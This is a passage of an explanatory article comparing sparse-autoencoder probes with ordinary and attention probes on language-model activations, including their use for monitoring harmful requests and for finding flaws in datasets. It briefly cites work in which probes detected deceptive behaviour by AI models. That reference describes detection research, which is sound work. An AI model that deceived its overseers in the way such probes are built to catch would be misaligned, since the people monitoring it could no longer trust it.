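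The ordinary probe made so few errors that an SAE probe could not have beaten it by a meaningful margin. The drop on the shifted data is more informative. Smith and colleagues had expected a sparse probe to ignore minor accidental cues and so hold up better than an ordinary probe when the data changed, but it held up worse. They also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which ordinary probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

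These findings, along with other groups' negative results on unlearning and steering, led the team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues argue that a major advance in interpretability should have produced more clear wins over baselines by then, though they don't call SAEs useless or say that everyone should stop working on them. They recommend less work on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on finding out why SAEs fall short on practical tasks.

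In December 2025, Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* described the team's broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards methods that researchers can test on today's models.

The DeepMind results are not fully independent of those of Kantamneni and colleagues, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects. However, a bias against SAEs seems unlikely, since DeepMind had invested heavily in them and Subhash and Josh write that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

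### Results in favour of SAE probes

The best-known positive result comes from Bricken and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, who tried to detect prompts related to biological weapons in a synthetic dataset. They used max pooling, so the probe's inputs were each latent's highest value in the prompt. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the SAE probe sometimes did slightly better than the baseline.

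For the baseline, Bricken and colleagues took the highest value of each raw coordinate in the same way. This puts the baseline at a disadvantage. The highest value of a "virus" latent shows whether viruses came up anywhere in the prompt. A raw coordinate usually has no such meaning, so its highest value may come from an unrelated token.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried a stronger baseline, an attention probe, which learns which tokens to read. It uses two learned vectors, q and v, and computes the score

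$$s=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u\cdot q}}$$

where x_t is the activation at token t. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe looks for there.

When both sides used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. Letting the SAE probes use every token raised this to 19.6%, and giving the baselines an attention probe lowered it to 8.7%. These percentages correspond to only 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 datasets in the paper's results table, although the paper says the experiment used 60. The attention probe therefore reduced the SAE probes' wins by about five datasets.

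The AUCs for four of those datasets show that the benefit of using every token depends on the task.

| Task | Ordinary probe, last token | Best SAE probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Happiness in a tweet | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Whether two statements are logically neutral | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

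(The SAE column shows the highest score among six probes, so it is slightly flattering to SAEs.)

The SAE probe and the attention probe, which can both use every token, beat the ordinary last-token probe on the first three tasks. The attention probe beat the SAE probe on two of these tasks, and the two were practically tied on the third. The ordinary probe was best on the fourth task. The model may have to combine both statements before it can represent the relationship between them, so the last token is a sensible place to look.

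Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also report that SAE probes beat baselines, on datasets related to AI safety. Their probes combine information from several tokens, use every latent in the dictionary, and convert each latent to 1 if its value is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. But according to Kantamneni and colleagues, the baselines had access to only one token. When they added the conversion step to their own pooled probes, the probes got worse, though this wasn't an exact replication because those probes used only 128 latents. A probe that uses an entire dictionary also loses much of the readability that makes SAEs attractive.

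More recently, Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues wrote in *Shaped SAEs* that improved SAEs, including theirs, have addressed the objections raised by Kantamneni and colleagues. Their SAEs beat the model's original activations on the SAEBench tasks, but the probes on those activations could read at most 32 of the 2,304 coordinates. This shows that 32 latents are more useful than 32 raw coordinates, not that they are more useful than the whole vector. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues also say that their marginal gains on the 113 datasets agree with the earlier finding that SAEs offer little advantage there. To answer the original objection, they would need to compare their SAEs with an ordinary probe that reads the whole vector.

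### Why a sparse probe loses

Since an activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error e, an ordinary probe's score is

$$w\cdot x+b=c+\sum_a z_a\,(w\cdot d_a)+w\cdot e$$

where c collects the constants, z_a is a latent's activation value and d_a is its direction. In the earlier example of the French contract, the French latent contributes 3.3 to the French probe's score, the legal latent contributes −0.4, the error contributes 0, and the constant is −1.5. The total is 1.4, as before.

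A sparse probe keeps only k terms of the sum, which it can reweight, and it can't use the error term. If a concept in that example depended on the third coordinate, which the SAE failed to capture, an ordinary probe could detect it but no probe on the two latents could.

Smith and colleagues measured how much the SAE's error lowers probe performance by training probes on its reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the shifted test. The missing information was nearly redundant on familiar data, which may be part of the reason the sparse probes looked fine there.

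Limiting the number of latents can reduce accuracy even more. Suppose many independent latents each carry weak evidence, so that each latent's average values on positive and negative texts differ by half a standard deviation. If the values are normally distributed, one latent gives an accuracy of about 60%, 16 latents give 84%, and 64 give 98%. An ordinary probe can combine all this evidence with any evidence in the reconstruction error.

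Choosing latents by mean difference can also go wrong, because a latent that tracks an accidental cue ranks as highly as one that tracks a real cue if both separate the training texts equally well. Smith and colleagues suggest this as one reason sparse probes did badly on shifted data.

### What a loss means for explanations

A dictionary's latents could be accurate even if a probe on them does worse than an ordinary probe. They could be incomplete, or the concept could require many of them. "Harmful intent" may depend on violence, deception, the user's tone and the labellers' own judgement, so even a perfect dictionary might need many latents to express it. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that a dictionary of the model's true features might have only a mild advantage over ordinary probes.

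A loss to the ordinary probe does count against the stronger hope that an SAE will provide a short list of latents for any concept that matters to people. Someone monitoring a model for harmful requests can't rely on a handful of latents to find them all, whether the SAE failed to learn the concept or the model spreads it over many features.

A win for the sparse probes would not have validated the latents' descriptions either. One latent separated headlines from the Obama administration from other headlines with an AUC of 0.78, although its description was about strings of numbers. Another detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The Obama latent appears to use an accidental cue, while the Italy latent seems to have a bad description. A reader who saw only the probe's accuracy and the descriptions could easily misunderstand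 both latents.

### Finding problems in a dataset

Latents have a better record for inspecting training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harmful intent. They corrected the formatting before running the comparison, so the ordinary probe's excellent score is partly due to using an SAE.

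Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. A latent that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In three of the news-topic tasks, a single latent had an AUC of about 0.99, apparently because it tracked the length of the text. A high score on these three tasks, which are among the 113 in sae-probes, is therefore little evidence that an SAE has learned about news topics.

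They also used a latent to find wrong labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences that experts labeled as grammatical or not. The latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, including in sentences labeled grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Three language models then classified 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. An earlier check with human judges had found 13% disagreement, so the models probably misclassified some of the sentences.

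When the vote disagreed with the labels, the single latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. But the two had about the same accuracy on the whole set, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences whose labels were right. This means it wasn't a better grammar detector overall.

Ordinary probes could find these problems too. Logistic regression also flagged the tobacco sentence. To understand the ChatGPT detector, Kantamneni and colleagues ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Subhash and Josh still found SAEs considerably easier for this, because Neuronpedia already provides descriptions and examples for each latent. They also suspect that their method for ordinary probes would miss a cue only second or third in importance.

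The SAE can come from a different model than the one the researcher wants to monitor. Smith and colleagues point out that one could use Gemma 2 and its SAEs to look for problems in a dataset before training a probe on a larger model, since the problems are in the data.

### Choosing a probe

An ordinary probe is the better default for a detector that will run automatically. If the evidence could appear anywhere in a long text, an attention probe is also worth trying. If a suitable SAE is available, an SAE probe can be compared too, as long as the final choice is based on validation data. If the detector will face new kinds of text, the validation data should include texts that differ from the training set in a similar way.

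A less accurate but readable probe makes more sense when a person will act on the explanation. For example, a researcher might want to know how two collections of text differ without having a particular concept in mind. An ordinary probe needs labels for what it should detect, whereas a dictionary can reveal differences that nobody thought to label. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues cite a 2026 position paper in which Peng and colleagues consider this kind of discovery the main use of SAEs. Even then, the researcher should read texts on which each latent is active instead of relying on its description.

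It is often possible to keep the ordinary probe and use the dictionary to explain it. Averaging the equation above over positive and negative texts, and subtracting, gives the difference between their average scores:

$$\bar{s}^{+}-\bar{s}^{-}=\sum_a (w\cdot d_a)(m_a^{+}-m_a^{-})+w\cdot(\bar{e}^{+}-\bar{e}^{-})$$

The terms in the sum are the attribution scores that TPP uses to rank latents, and the last term, the error, is the part of the difference that the SAE misses. Suppose the average scores differ by 5, with three readable latents contributing 4, the other latents 0.5 and the error 0.5. Those three latents explain most of the difference, and the detector loses no accuracy. If the error contributed 3 of the 5 instead, the dictionary would explain this probe poorly, even if its latents looked sensible.
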